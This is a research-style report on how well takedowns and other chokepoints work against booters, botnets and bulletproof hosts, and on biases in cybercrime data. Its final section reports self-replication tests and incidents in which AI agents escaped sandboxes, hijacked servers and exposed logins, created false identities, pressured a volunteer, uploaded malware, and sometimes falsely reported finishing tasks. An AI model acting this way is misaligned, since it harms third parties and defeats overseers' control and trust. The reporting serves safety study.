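This design has no control group, because a takedown affects customers all over the world and usually leaves no untouched group to compare them with. Anything else that happened in the same weeks can therefore look like an effect of the takedown. Displacement is another problem, since customers may move to another booter and the attacks continue. A count of all attacks allows for that, but it misses customers who switch to a kind of attack that the researchers can't see.

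Researchers also have some freedom in matching drops in attacks to events. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, then checked what had happened at the time. About a dozen arrests, sentencings and closures took place in those three years, so some of the matches could be coincidences.

One police campaign provided a comparison group. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had risen throughout 2017 but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. British and American customers often use the same online communities, and attackers tend to choose victims in their own country, so the difference is fairly good evidence that the adverts worked.

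### Two waves of seizures

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the most extensive action against booters up to that time. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. In May 2023 American authorities seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December.

The researchers worked with the police and ran the page shown on the seized domains, so they could log visits. For earlier traffic, they used estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company. They counted attacks using four datasets. Two, Hopscotch and AmpPot, came from honeypots, decoy machines that record attackers' attempts to use them. The third came from customers of Netscout, a network protection company, and the fourth from the running totals that many booters publish to attract customers.

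Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours offline. All 11 seized in May came back, after a median of 42 hours. Most of the domains that replaced the December ones were nearly identical to them, and booters announced their new addresses on Telegram. But the sites that returned after December got 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had.

The number of attacks fell in December but returned to its earlier level within about six weeks, a much better recovery than the seized booters made. Vu and colleagues found that new, smaller booters accounted for the recovery in the self-reported figures. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half the self-reported attacks, survived both waves and stayed about the same size. Many customers already knew of other booters, since a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites visited more than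 one of them.

The table compares the fall in attacks in December 2022 with what happened at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. The percentages are converted from the model's estimates, and "no clear change" means the estimate could easily be due to chance. UDP is the type of internet traffic most associated with booters, and TCP is another type.

| Data | Weekly attacks before and after the December 2022 seizures | Modelled change, December 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
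|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (UDP) | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot (UDP) | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | No clear change |
| Netscout (UDP) | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Netscout (TCP) | 300,000 to 240,000 | No clear change | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | No clear change |

The booters' totals are over a thousand times as high as Hopscotch's, so only the changes are worth comparing. In the Hopscotch data and Netscout's UDP data, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021 as they did after the seizures. AmpPot and the booters' own totals provide stronger evidence that the seizures had an effect. The data cover only two Christmases, so it is hard for any model to separate a seasonal lull from the effect of a takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured drop as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

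The seizures in May had no statistically significant effect in any dataset. They were smaller than December's, and the least committed operators had probably left already, since 23 booters never returned after December. The remaining operators were also better prepared. The median time between registering a new domain and getting the site back online fell from eight hours to two. They also relied less on American companies, which had registered 88% of the domains seized in December but 69% of those seized in May. If part of the fall in December was a Christmas lull, the lack of a fall in May is also less surprising.

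*Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary for general readers on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that even a short disruption is worthwhile when attacks are common, such as during school holidays. Short disruptions would help more if police could reliably predict when attacks will be common. Police time seizures for Christmas because they expect more attacks then, but Vu and colleagues note that drops in attacks around Christmas are also common.

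### Did the 2018 seizures help victims?

Collier and colleagues compared earlier actions, using honeypots and booters' own totals. They found five significant drops in the honeypot data:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
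| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Some countries differed greatly from these global averages. After the action against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled while those on several other countries fell. Collier and colleagues think customers were taking revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

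The December 2018 seizures also shrank the market. Two of the three largest booters closed, and the third ended up with about 60% of what remained. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. Vu and colleagues say that recovery took roughly six weeks in both 2018 and 2022, but Collier and colleagues found that attacks stayed low for at least ten weeks after the 2018 seizures.

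Kopp, Santanna and colleagues studied the same seizures in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) and found no significant benefit to victims. They had bought attacks on their own equipment from four booters, so they knew what the attack traffic looked like. They then searched for similar traffic at two internet providers and at an exchange, where many networks connect to each other.

Many booters use reflection. The attacker sends small requests to other people's machines, giving the victim's address as the sender, and those machines (reflectors) send much larger replies to the victim. After the seizures, requests to one kind of reflector fell by more than 70% at the exchange, but Kopp and colleagues found no significant fall in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack.

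The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Honeypots pose as reflectors, so Collier and colleagues measured close to the point where Kopp and colleagues also found a large drop. To avoid false alarms, Kopp and colleagues counted only victims of fairly large attacks of one type, so they could have missed a fall in small ones. Collier and colleagues also suggest that Kopp and colleagues' four months of data were too few to allow for seasonal changes, which may have hidden some of the effect.

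Kopp and colleagues' simpler explanation is that the FBI seized the booters' websites but the reflectors stayed online for anyone to use. The FBI seized the sites of two of the booters that the researchers had paid, and one soon returned. Its replacement site used an address registered six months earlier, accepted customers' old logins, and was among the world's million most popular sites within three days.

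### McColo, Emotet and Operation Endgame

Botnets usually take longer to rebuild than websites. On 11 November 2008, two network providers disconnected McColo, a Californian host whose customers included the controllers of six major botnets. *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008) reports that the security company FireEye saw more than 450,000 infected machines failing to reach their controllers. When McColo briefly reconnected through another network, the machines began sending spam again, according to Spamhaus.

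After McColo was shut down, Spamhaus recorded a fall of about 60% in attempts to deliver spam, but other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures probably came from organisations that counted spam only after blocking known bad addresses. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found a similar discrepancy at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Messages to addresses that didn't exist fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000, while the spam that reached the provider's content filters fell much less steeply. The disconnected botnets had evidently sent a lot of the spam that was easiest to block.

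*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to recover fully. eWeek reports that the security company MessageLabs dated the recovery to February 2009, a month earlier than Google did. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggests that spammers had begun either to build sturdier botnets that each sent less spam or to hold back to avoid drawing attention to another host.

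Later disconnections had less effect. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered less than a month after the host 3FN went offline, and two days after Real Host did. These hosts may have mattered less to spammers than McColo, so the shorter recoveries don't prove that spammers had become more resilient. Security companies and governments then targeted botnets and crippled several, but spam held fairly steady in early 2010. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

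Emotet, a botnet that spread by email and gave other criminals access to infected computers, stayed offline longer. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers, and in April they used that control to remove the malware from infected machines. Emotet's operators therefore lost the machines themselves, whereas McColo's customers had only lost contact with theirs. Emotet returned in November 2021, almost ten months after the takedown, when computers infected with another gang's malware, TrickBot, began to install it.

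Operation Endgame, a joint campaign by police in Europe, North America and Australia, has acted against cybercrime infrastructure repeatedly. In May 2024 it attacked several botnets that together controlled millions of computers, and police made four arrests. A year later they took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and issued arrest warrants for 20 suspects. According to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, the 2025 targets included successor groups that had emerged in the year since the first action.

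In November 2025, Operation Endgame took down 1,025 servers, some of them used by Rhadamanthys, an infostealer (malware that steals passwords and other data). The next big action ran from 15 to 19 June 2026, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). Its targets included two more malware tools, Amadey and StealC, which Microsoft had linked to over 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. The Dutch police (Politie) announced in *Operation Endgame* that they had "once again" taken infostealers offline. Police and companies also acted against SocGholish, which had been spreading malware through hacked websites since 2017, and cleaned 14,971 of those sites.

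Operation Endgame's totals measure how much the police took away, but not how much crime fell as a result. Measuring that would require counting infections or thefts for months before and after each action, as Vu and colleagues did for attacks.

### What makes a disruption last?

Arrests don't seem to explain which disruptions last. The Webstresser takedown combined a seizure with arrests, and its effect lasted three weeks. HackForums' closure of its booter section involved no arrests, yet attacks stayed low for 13 weeks. An operator in custody can't reopen the site the next day, but Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to be effective.

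The closure at HackForums made it harder for customers to find and compare booters. In 2022 and 2023 the police also tried to undermine customers' trust. The NCA set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them they were breaking the law. On their busiest day these sites drew about a third as many visits as the seized and revived booters, though interest faded within about a week. Messages on the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. Vu and colleagues also found more fear of arrest on HackForums than researchers had found five years earlier.

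Such tactics probably work better on booters' customers than they would on professional criminals. Only about 2% of visits to seized booters came through a known proxy or similar service, which suggests most customers weren't used to hiding. The NCA's Google adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but attacks on British targets began to rise again within months after the campaign ended.

Losing a payment route may do more lasting damage than a seizure. The booter vDOS was still earning only about half its peak income a year after PayPal acted against it, while the drops in attacks that followed seizures were all much shorter. The comparison is imperfect because it sets one booter's income against the total number of attacks. Operation Endgame now also targets money. In June 2026, the authorities and their partners flagged more than €41 million in cryptocurrency to restrict its use.

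Repeated takedowns should help in theory, but how much they help depends on how often police can act. The nine booters hit in both waves were seized 142 days apart and took a median of 27 hours to return, so a typical one was offline for less than 1% of the time. If police had seized them every week and each return had taken 42 hours, they would have been offline for a quarter of the time. But Vu and colleagues point out that police need a long time to gather evidence and complete legal procedures, while an operator can set up a new domain within hours.

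A booter's domain could last for months between seizures, and the business often outlived the domain. Replacing a domain took little money and a day or two of work, but the revived sites failed to recover 80–90% of their visits, which was a much larger loss. Botnet operators had less need of a well-known website. Their main difficulty was regaining control of infected machines or finding new ones. That took McColo's customers three or four months and Emotet almost ten, but a spammer who could rent someone else's botnet didn't have to wait.

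## What does the record leave out, and which way does that bias it?

Every measurement of cybercrime is incomplete. A cloud provider counts the attempts it blocked, police seize one company's records, and researchers watch a few dozen decoy machines. The missing data can make a chokepoint look more or less porous than it is.

Both errors can arise from the same events. In an invented example, fraudsters make 1,000 attempts to open accounts at a cloud provider. The provider refuses 800 and accepts 200, then discovers and closes 50 of those. The true pass rate is 20%, but the provider knows of only 850 fraudulent attempts, 50 of which got through, so it calculates a pass rate of 6%. If police then seize the files of the gang that sold the 200 accounts, the files will list 200 successes and no refusals, so a reader could easily conclude that the provider lets everyone in.

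The provider's mistake is detection bias. Abuse that nobody notices is never counted, so the chokepoint looks tighter than it is. The gang's files have survivorship bias, because they cover only the attempts that succeeded, which makes the chokepoint look more porous than it is. Neither source includes the total number of attempts, which is the right denominator.

### Refusals that left no trace

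The records of the bulletproof host MaxiDed omit the applications that suppliers turned down. Of the servers that its merchants obtained, suppliers shut down 19% early, and 81% lasted the full lease. If suppliers had refused four applications in five, only 16% of attempts would have produced a server that lasted its lease. If they had refused one in ten, 73% would have. The 19% fits either case because it covers only servers that suppliers had already approved.

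Similarly, the stolen-card shop's records show what buyers paid for cards, but not how many purchases the buyers then attempted or how many the banks declined.

Survivorship bias also affects which criminal businesses researchers can study. If 100 people try to set up a bulletproof host and 95 give up within a month because nobody will sell to them, the chokepoints have worked well, but police and researchers will learn mostly about the other five.

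### Abuse that nobody noticed

Detection bias can be just as large. Sysdig, for example, had found only about 2% of PurpleUrchin's accounts when it exposed the campaign.

A long-running puzzle about phishing sites shows how detection bias affects survival times. These sites imitate a bank or other company to collect passwords, and banks hire takedown companies to remove them. The companies reckoned they did this within a few hours, but Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, checked reported sites twice an hour and found that ordinary ones stayed up for an average of 62 hours.

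Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* gives the explanation that Moore and Clayton later found, which is that takedown companies did not share their lists of sites with each other. A company therefore did nothing about a site imitating its client bank if only a competitor knew about the site. Sites that the responsible company never learned about lasted about five days longer. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the company hired to remove them.

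These figures roughly explain the puzzle. If a company removes two-thirds of the pages within a day and the other third stay up for six days, the average lifetime is 2.7 days, or 64 hours. The company can truthfully report a removal time of one day because its statistics omit the pages it never saw.

Companies had commercial reasons to keep their lists private. Eric Olson, a vice-president at the security company Cyveillance, replied to the post that finding phishing sites takes a lot of investment. He argued that if the best companies had to give their data to weaker competitors, they would invest in other products instead, and banks would be less well protected. He may be right about the incentives, but while the lists are private, no company can measure how many phishing sites it misses.

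### Why long-lived accounts turn up too often

Even a complete count of everything running on one day can be misleading about survival time. Suppose criminals open 100 accounts a day, of which 90 last one day and ten last 100 days. The average account lasts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 days.

An investigator who lists every account running on a random day will find the 90 short-lived accounts opened that day and 1,000 long-lived accounts, ten from each of the last 100 days. Long-lived accounts are therefore 92% of the list but only 10% of the accounts that criminals open. The accounts on the list have an average total life of about 92 days, more than eight times the average for all accounts opened.

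This is length-biased sampling. An account that lasts T days can turn up on T different days, so its chance of being on the list is proportional to T. Weighting each lifetime in this way gives a general formula:

average life of accounts found running = E[T²] / E[T]

Here E[T] is the average lifetime and E[T²] is the average of the squared lifetimes. In the example, E[T²] is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 100² = 1,000.9, and dividing by E[T], which is 10.9, gives 91.8 days. The bias is zero if every account lasts equally long, and it grows as lifetimes become more uneven.

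Half of the ordinary phishing sites that Moore and Clayton followed were gone within 20 hours, but one lasted more than 17 weeks. The lifetimes closely matched a lognormal distribution, a curve with many small values and a long tail of large ones, with parameters µ = 3.011 and σ = 1.467. A sample of the sites running at one moment would greatly overestimate the true average of two and a half days, because longer-lived sites are more likely to be in it. The average lifetime in such a sample would be e^(µ + 1.5σ²), which is 512 hours, or about 21 days. It would still be about 15 days if no site could last longer than 17 weeks.

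Moore and Clayton avoided this error by following each site from the first report until its removal. But they left out sites that were already gone when they first checked, which made their average site lifetime too high, and they couldn't count the time before anyone reported a site, which made the average too low.

Blacklists and police raids both tend to overrepresent long-lived operations, because they catch whatever is running at the time. MaxiDed's database has less of this bias, since it covers seven years of leases, including short ones. But MaxiDed itself had to last long enough for police to investigate it. A seven-year investigation like the one into Media Land is unlikely to target a host that closes after six months.

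### Estimating what nobody saw

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, can also estimate how many criminal websites exist from two lists of them. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of all the fish they caught the first time.

Suppose one list has 400 sites, another has 300, and 60 sites are on both. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 300 sites, or 20%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the sites, the first list must contain about 20% of them too, so the total is 400 / 0.2 = 2,000. The general formula is:

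estimated total = (size of first list × size of second list) / number on both

Together the lists name 640 different sites, so they miss about 1,360 of the estimated 2,000. *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks* (Thomas, Clayton and Beresford) also gives a formula for the uncertainty due to chance, which multiplies the estimate by √(1/400 + 1/300 + 1/60), or 0.15. The uncertainty is therefore 300 sites in either direction.

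Uncertainty from chance is often a smaller problem than the method's assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that a site on one is no more likely than any other site to be on the other. Lists that take reports from the same source break this assumption. If there are 2,000 sites but a shared source raises the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimate falls to 1,000. Lists that specialise in different kinds of site overlap less, and an overlap of 30 would raise the estimate to 4,000. The estimate also leaves out sites that could never appear on either list, because they don't affect the overlap.

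Weaver and Collins (2007), in *Fishing for phishes*, applied the method to two sets of phishing reports covering 80 days. They grouped similar phishing attempts into scams, so that a scam with many web addresses counted once. They estimated that the reports had captured about 40% of the scams but 80% of the blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses that the scammers used. One block can host several scams, and a report of any one of them is enough to list the block. The 80% figure could therefore greatly overstate the share of scams that researchers know about. If the two sets of reports shared sources, the true coverage of both scams and blocks was lower than estimated.

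### When the estimates met the criminals' own records

Researchers can rarely check such estimates, but Thomas and colleagues could. They ran the Hopscotch honeypots, which later supplied data for the studies of booter takedowns. They used the overlap between groups of honeypots to estimate that they saw between 85.1% and 96.6% of attacks on average, depending on which internet service the attackers misused.

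They then compared their data with leaked records from booters. The honeypots had recorded 91% of vDOS's attacks that misused NTP, a service that sets computers' clocks, but only 2% of those that misused DNS, the system that looks up web domains. For another booter, CMDBooter, they had recorded 14% of the NTP attacks and 1% of the DNS attacks.

The DNS estimate had been 85%, averaged over only the days with enough data. Thomas and colleagues had already noticed that their coverage was often low from spring 2016. They explain that the method works when attackers have found the honeypots and use them, but it can't account for attackers who never use them.

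Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers had often argued that their honeypots detected nearly all attacks because adding more honeypots revealed few new ones. Nawrocki and colleagues reproduced that pattern with three months of data from the same honeypot network, whose ten best machines for NTP detected 87% of the victims that the whole network detected. But the honeypots had detected at most 11% of the attacks that a leading protection company had recorded against its customers.

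Loosening the definition of an attack recovered few of the missing attacks, because the honeypots had received no traffic from most of them. Attackers may prefer machines that send large replies, while researchers limit honeypots' replies to avoid harming victims. The protection company's data were also incomplete, but the company had up to 22% of the market, and honeypots with nearly complete coverage should have recorded most of the attacks in its data.

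This matters for the studies of takedowns, which used honeypots to measure changes in the number of attacks. The measured change can be accurate even if the honeypots record only a tenth of attacks, provided they record the same share before and after the takedown. But suppose there are 100,000 attacks a week, the honeypots record 10,000 of them, and a takedown stops 4,000. The true fall is 4%, but the honeypots would show a fall of 40% if they had been recording all 4,000 of the stopped attacks, and no change if they had been recording none of them. Studies that use several data sources, as Vu and colleagues' did, are less vulnerable to this error.

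### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Estimates of cybercrime losses have different problems, because many come from surveys. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, describe a survey of 1,000 people representing a population of 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one claimed loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

Some survey respondents exaggerate, misremember or misunderstand the question. In a poll about voting, such mistakes can partly cancel out, but in a survey of losses they tend to raise the total, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the total by $500, while one who reports a $500 loss as $50,000 raises it by $49,500. In a 2006 survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, researchers threw out two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the total and tripled it.

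The problem is worse for rare crimes, because only a few respondents have anything to report. One survey of 4,000 people appears to have based its phishing findings on about three victims. If a crime affects 1% of people and another 1% invent a story, half of the reported cases could be false. Victims may also be more likely than other people to respond, and if they are five times as likely, a survey will overestimate the crime rate about fivefold.

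Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the mean loss with the median. A mean far above the median shows that a few large losses dominate the total. For American household wealth, which is very unequal, the mean is about four times the median. Among complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center that reported a loss and were referred to the police, the mean was $5,580 and the median $575, a ratio of almost ten. Florêncio and Herley would disregard any estimate published without a median or another measure of how concentrated the losses are.

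Surveys can also underestimate losses when a few victims suffer most of them, because a small sample may include none of those victims. Florêncio and Herley conclude that cybercrime surveys deserve no trust at all, and their evidence suggests that large overestimates are more of a risk than underestimates.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *A Profitless Endeavor*, argued that public estimates of phishing losses were up to 50 times too high. According to Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, they estimated American losses at $61 million a year, while the research company Gartner estimated $3.2 billion for 2007.

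Survey errors can enter an estimate even when researchers measure the crime directly. Moore and Clayton estimated that phishing cost at least $320 million a year. They counted phishing sites and used visitor records to estimate about 30 victims per site, but took the loss per victim, $572, from a Gartner survey. They then doubled the result to allow for a gang whose victims they couldn't count. A year later they used the same model to estimate that takedown companies' failure to share lists put another $326 million a year at risk. Both estimates are proportional to Gartner's figure, so if it was ten times too high, they were too.

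### Who publishes the numbers

Florêncio and Herley quote other researchers' complaint that many security statistics come from companies and police forces with an interest in making the problem look larger or smaller. Security companies benefit if customers think the threat is large. Cloud providers would rather publish how many fake accounts they blocked than how many they missed, and police announce how many servers they seized.

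Organisations can bias the record with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. Microsoft's count of blocked sign-ups and DataDome's advertised accuracy could both be correct without showing how much abuse gets through. UK Finance publishes successful card fraud as well as prevented fraud, but its figures can't include charges that nobody recognised as fraudulent.

Insurers should want an accurate figure for expected losses, since they can lose money by guessing too low and customers by guessing too high. But in 2010 an executive at the insurer Chubb said the industry had no data on expected losses. *Sizing cybercrime* (2015) reviewed commercial and academic research and still found no reliable, consistent data on the size of the problem over time.

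### Hosts that police chose to investigate

The best evidence on bulletproof hosting comes from two companies whose records police seized. Bijmans and colleagues point out that such records exist only because investigators targeted a particular company, and that most bad hosts never face a takedown. It is hard to predict which way this biases the evidence. Police may choose hosts that have grown large and notorious, which would make the business look easier than it is for most people who try it. But police can reach careless hosts more easily than careful ones, and hosts in the Netherlands more easily than hosts in Russia, so the hosts they never catch may be better at keeping their servers online.

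Researchers can study many more hosts from outside, but can easily misjudge them. A large, honest host may have more criminal customers than a small, dishonest one because it has more customers overall. If a phishing page stays online after a complaint, an outsider can't tell whether the host ignored the complaint or passed it on to a customer who ignored it.

Bijmans and colleagues tested some of the usual warning signs on the Dutch company from their study, which police called bulletproof, and on three other hosts with bad reputations and three reputable Dutch ones. One sign is that a host uses blocks of internet addresses for only a short time. At the Dutch company, 43% of these periods of use lasted less than six months, compared with 47–81% at the reputable hosts, so by this measure it looked more stable than they did.

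Turnover in address space was a better sign of a bad host. The bad hosts added and dropped large parts of their address space each year, while the reputable ones dropped very little. But seven hosts are too few to show how often an honest company would have the same turnover.

A host's complaint records also leave out abuse that nobody reported. If victims complained about only half of the abuse on the Dutch company's network, the share of all abuse that led to a notification would be half the published rate. Researchers therefore need outside measurements to find the abuse and the host's records to learn how it responded.

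### How each kind of evidence is likely to err

In this table, "too porous" means that the evidence makes chokepoints look more porous than they are, and "too tight" means the opposite.

| Evidence | Missing denominator | Likely error | Data that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of working criminal services | All attempts to rent or buy, including those that suppliers refused | Too porous | Suppliers' records of refusals, or test applications under false names |
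| Providers' counts of blocked attempts | All fraudulent attempts, including those that nobody noticed | Too tight | Close checks on a random sample of accepted accounts |
| Accounts or servers found running on one day | Everything opened over a period, including what has already closed | Too porous | Start and end dates for every account opened in that period |
| Takedown companies' removal times | All criminal sites, including those the company never found | Too tight | Lists pooled from several companies |
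| Honeypot counts | All attacks, including those that used no honeypots | Too tight for totals, either way for changes | Records from victims, network operators and booters |
| Capture-recapture estimates | Sites that no list could find | Too tight, especially if lists share sources | Lists from unrelated sources, or criminals' own records |
| Surveys of losses | Victims and non-victims who didn't answer | Usually too porous | Bank records, much larger samples and published medians |
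| Prosecutions and police seizures | All criminal operations, including those that police never investigated | Either way | A random sample of complaints, followed to their outcome |
| Outside measurements of a host | All complaints the host received, and what it did about them | Either way | The host's own complaint and customer records |

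## What have AI agents acting without permission managed so far?

The cybercrime record shows what people have done, which is only indirect evidence about AI agents. The direct evidence is newer and much thinner. Some comes from tests in which researchers told agents to obtain servers and money, and the rest from incidents in which agents used computers, accounts or websites that nobody had meant them to use.

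### Tests of whether an agent could copy itself

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for self-replication. *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four abilities: getting hold of the agent's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing, installing a working copy of the agent on a new machine, and keeping that copy running without people regaining control.

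AISI wrote 20 families of tasks to test these abilities. In one, the agent must sign up for an AWS account and pass the email and text-message checks. In another, it must install a copy of itself on a network of machines, and the copy must then do the same. In a third, it must pass a simple KYC check that requires a selfie and a matching identity card. For safety, AISI ran everything in a sealed environment and used simulated cloud providers and payment companies where it could.

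The best of the seven models scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 families, or on nine if only the hardest version of each counts. The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing a server of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, though AISI expected scores to improve quickly as models got better at generating images.

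The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of passing (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Allowing ten attempts is reasonable when a failed application has no consequences, as with a free trial, but not when each attempt uses up a stolen card. Other features of the tests could have lowered the scores. Some models identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue, and some reported finishing a task without doing anything.

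These results are now out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models still did best at obtaining compute and money, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

A real agent would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages and one attempt at each, it would get through all four 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Retrying would raise that figure and getting caught would lower it. AISI thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but AI companies have released much stronger models since.

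Other tests measure what agents do without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave more than 20 agents realistic jobs, measured how often and how severely their self-copying got out of control, and found significant risks. In September 2026 AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outside software projects when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). That test measured willingness to attack, so its results can't update the RepliBench scores.

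### What a simulated provider cannot show

RepliBench's simulated cloud provider can show whether an agent can complete the application, which was not the hard part for Charles Parks or PurpleUrchin's operators. The simulation has no bank that declines the card, no fraud team that links ten applications to one owner, no victims who complain, and no billing department that closes the account two months later. RepliBench therefore doesn't measure how often agents would pass a real company's checks, how long their accounts would survive, how much replacing them would cost, or how far the agents could scale.

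The tests can also make replication look harder than it is. AISI's reasoning that a model probably can't replicate if it fails any of the component tasks holds only for an agent that needs all of them. An agent that fails an identity check may find a seller that doesn't make one, as customers of the bulletproof host MaxiDed did. An AI program that spread by breaking into one machine after another would avoid sign-up and payment checks, although it would still need machines that could run its model or a connection to a model elsewhere. But AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

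### The agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency

In a paper that drew press attention in March 2026, a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training without being asked to. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the agent also opened a connection to an outside computer.

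The team's internal security alarms detected the activity, and the researchers responded by tightening the agent's restrictions and changing its training. Axios doesn't report how long the mining lasted or whether it earned anything. The agent was already running on a powerful system that somebody else was paying for, so it didn't need to pass a provider's checks. It was more like a thief inside a paying customer's cloud account than a new customer using a false name.

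### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The most serious incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they reached it on 8 July and searched for material that would help them complete their tests. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report.

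Everything the agents used belonged to somebody else. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and used login details that its customers had left exposed online. They stored files in a customer's account at another service, which OpenAI doesn't name, and worked through a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. In May, during unrelated work, other OpenAI agents had used exposed logins to put a small program online at Hugging Face. Checks on new customers would have made no difference, as with other account takeovers.

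Hugging Face noticed the July break-in first and announced a security incident on 16 July, no more than five days after the agents got in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its systems, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. It took OpenAI 12 days from the agents' first contact with the internet to connect them with the break-in.

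OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a test of this kind but decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service, and they shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that a month before the June alert, an internal team had seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. The company therefore had, for weeks, some of the evidence it needed, and the delay came largely from how staff interpreted that evidence.

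Hugging Face could cancel the stolen logins, and had already replaced at least two when OpenAI got in touch, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves. It halted the tests soon after the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had full control of the machines, but it still took ten days from the alert to find every version that was running.

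### Accounts that agents opened for themselves

Two other incidents are closer to the sign-up fraud that cloud providers deal with, because the agents opened accounts of their own.

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July 2026, 17 of them by agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent created several false identities on GitHub and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

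AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, up to three days after the activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. GitHub could have closed the accounts earlier, but AISI credits its own monitoring with the discovery, and the two organisations removed what the agent had left behind only afterwards. In the meantime, some of the accounts outlasted the run that created them, and later agents found and reused them. This is a small piece of evidence on how long such accounts survive, but nobody would expect free accounts on a code-sharing site to get as much scrutiny as a request for GPUs.

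In the other incident, PyPI, a public library of software, acted against the agent before the agent's owner did. An agent using Mythos 5 obtained an email address and a PyPI account, according to the security company Sophos. It then uploaded a malicious program, treating this as part of a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the program stayed up for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's security systems took it down, according to the news site The Decoder. An hour is short by the standards of cybercrime, but it was long enough for the agent to steal login details from a security company and get further into its systems.

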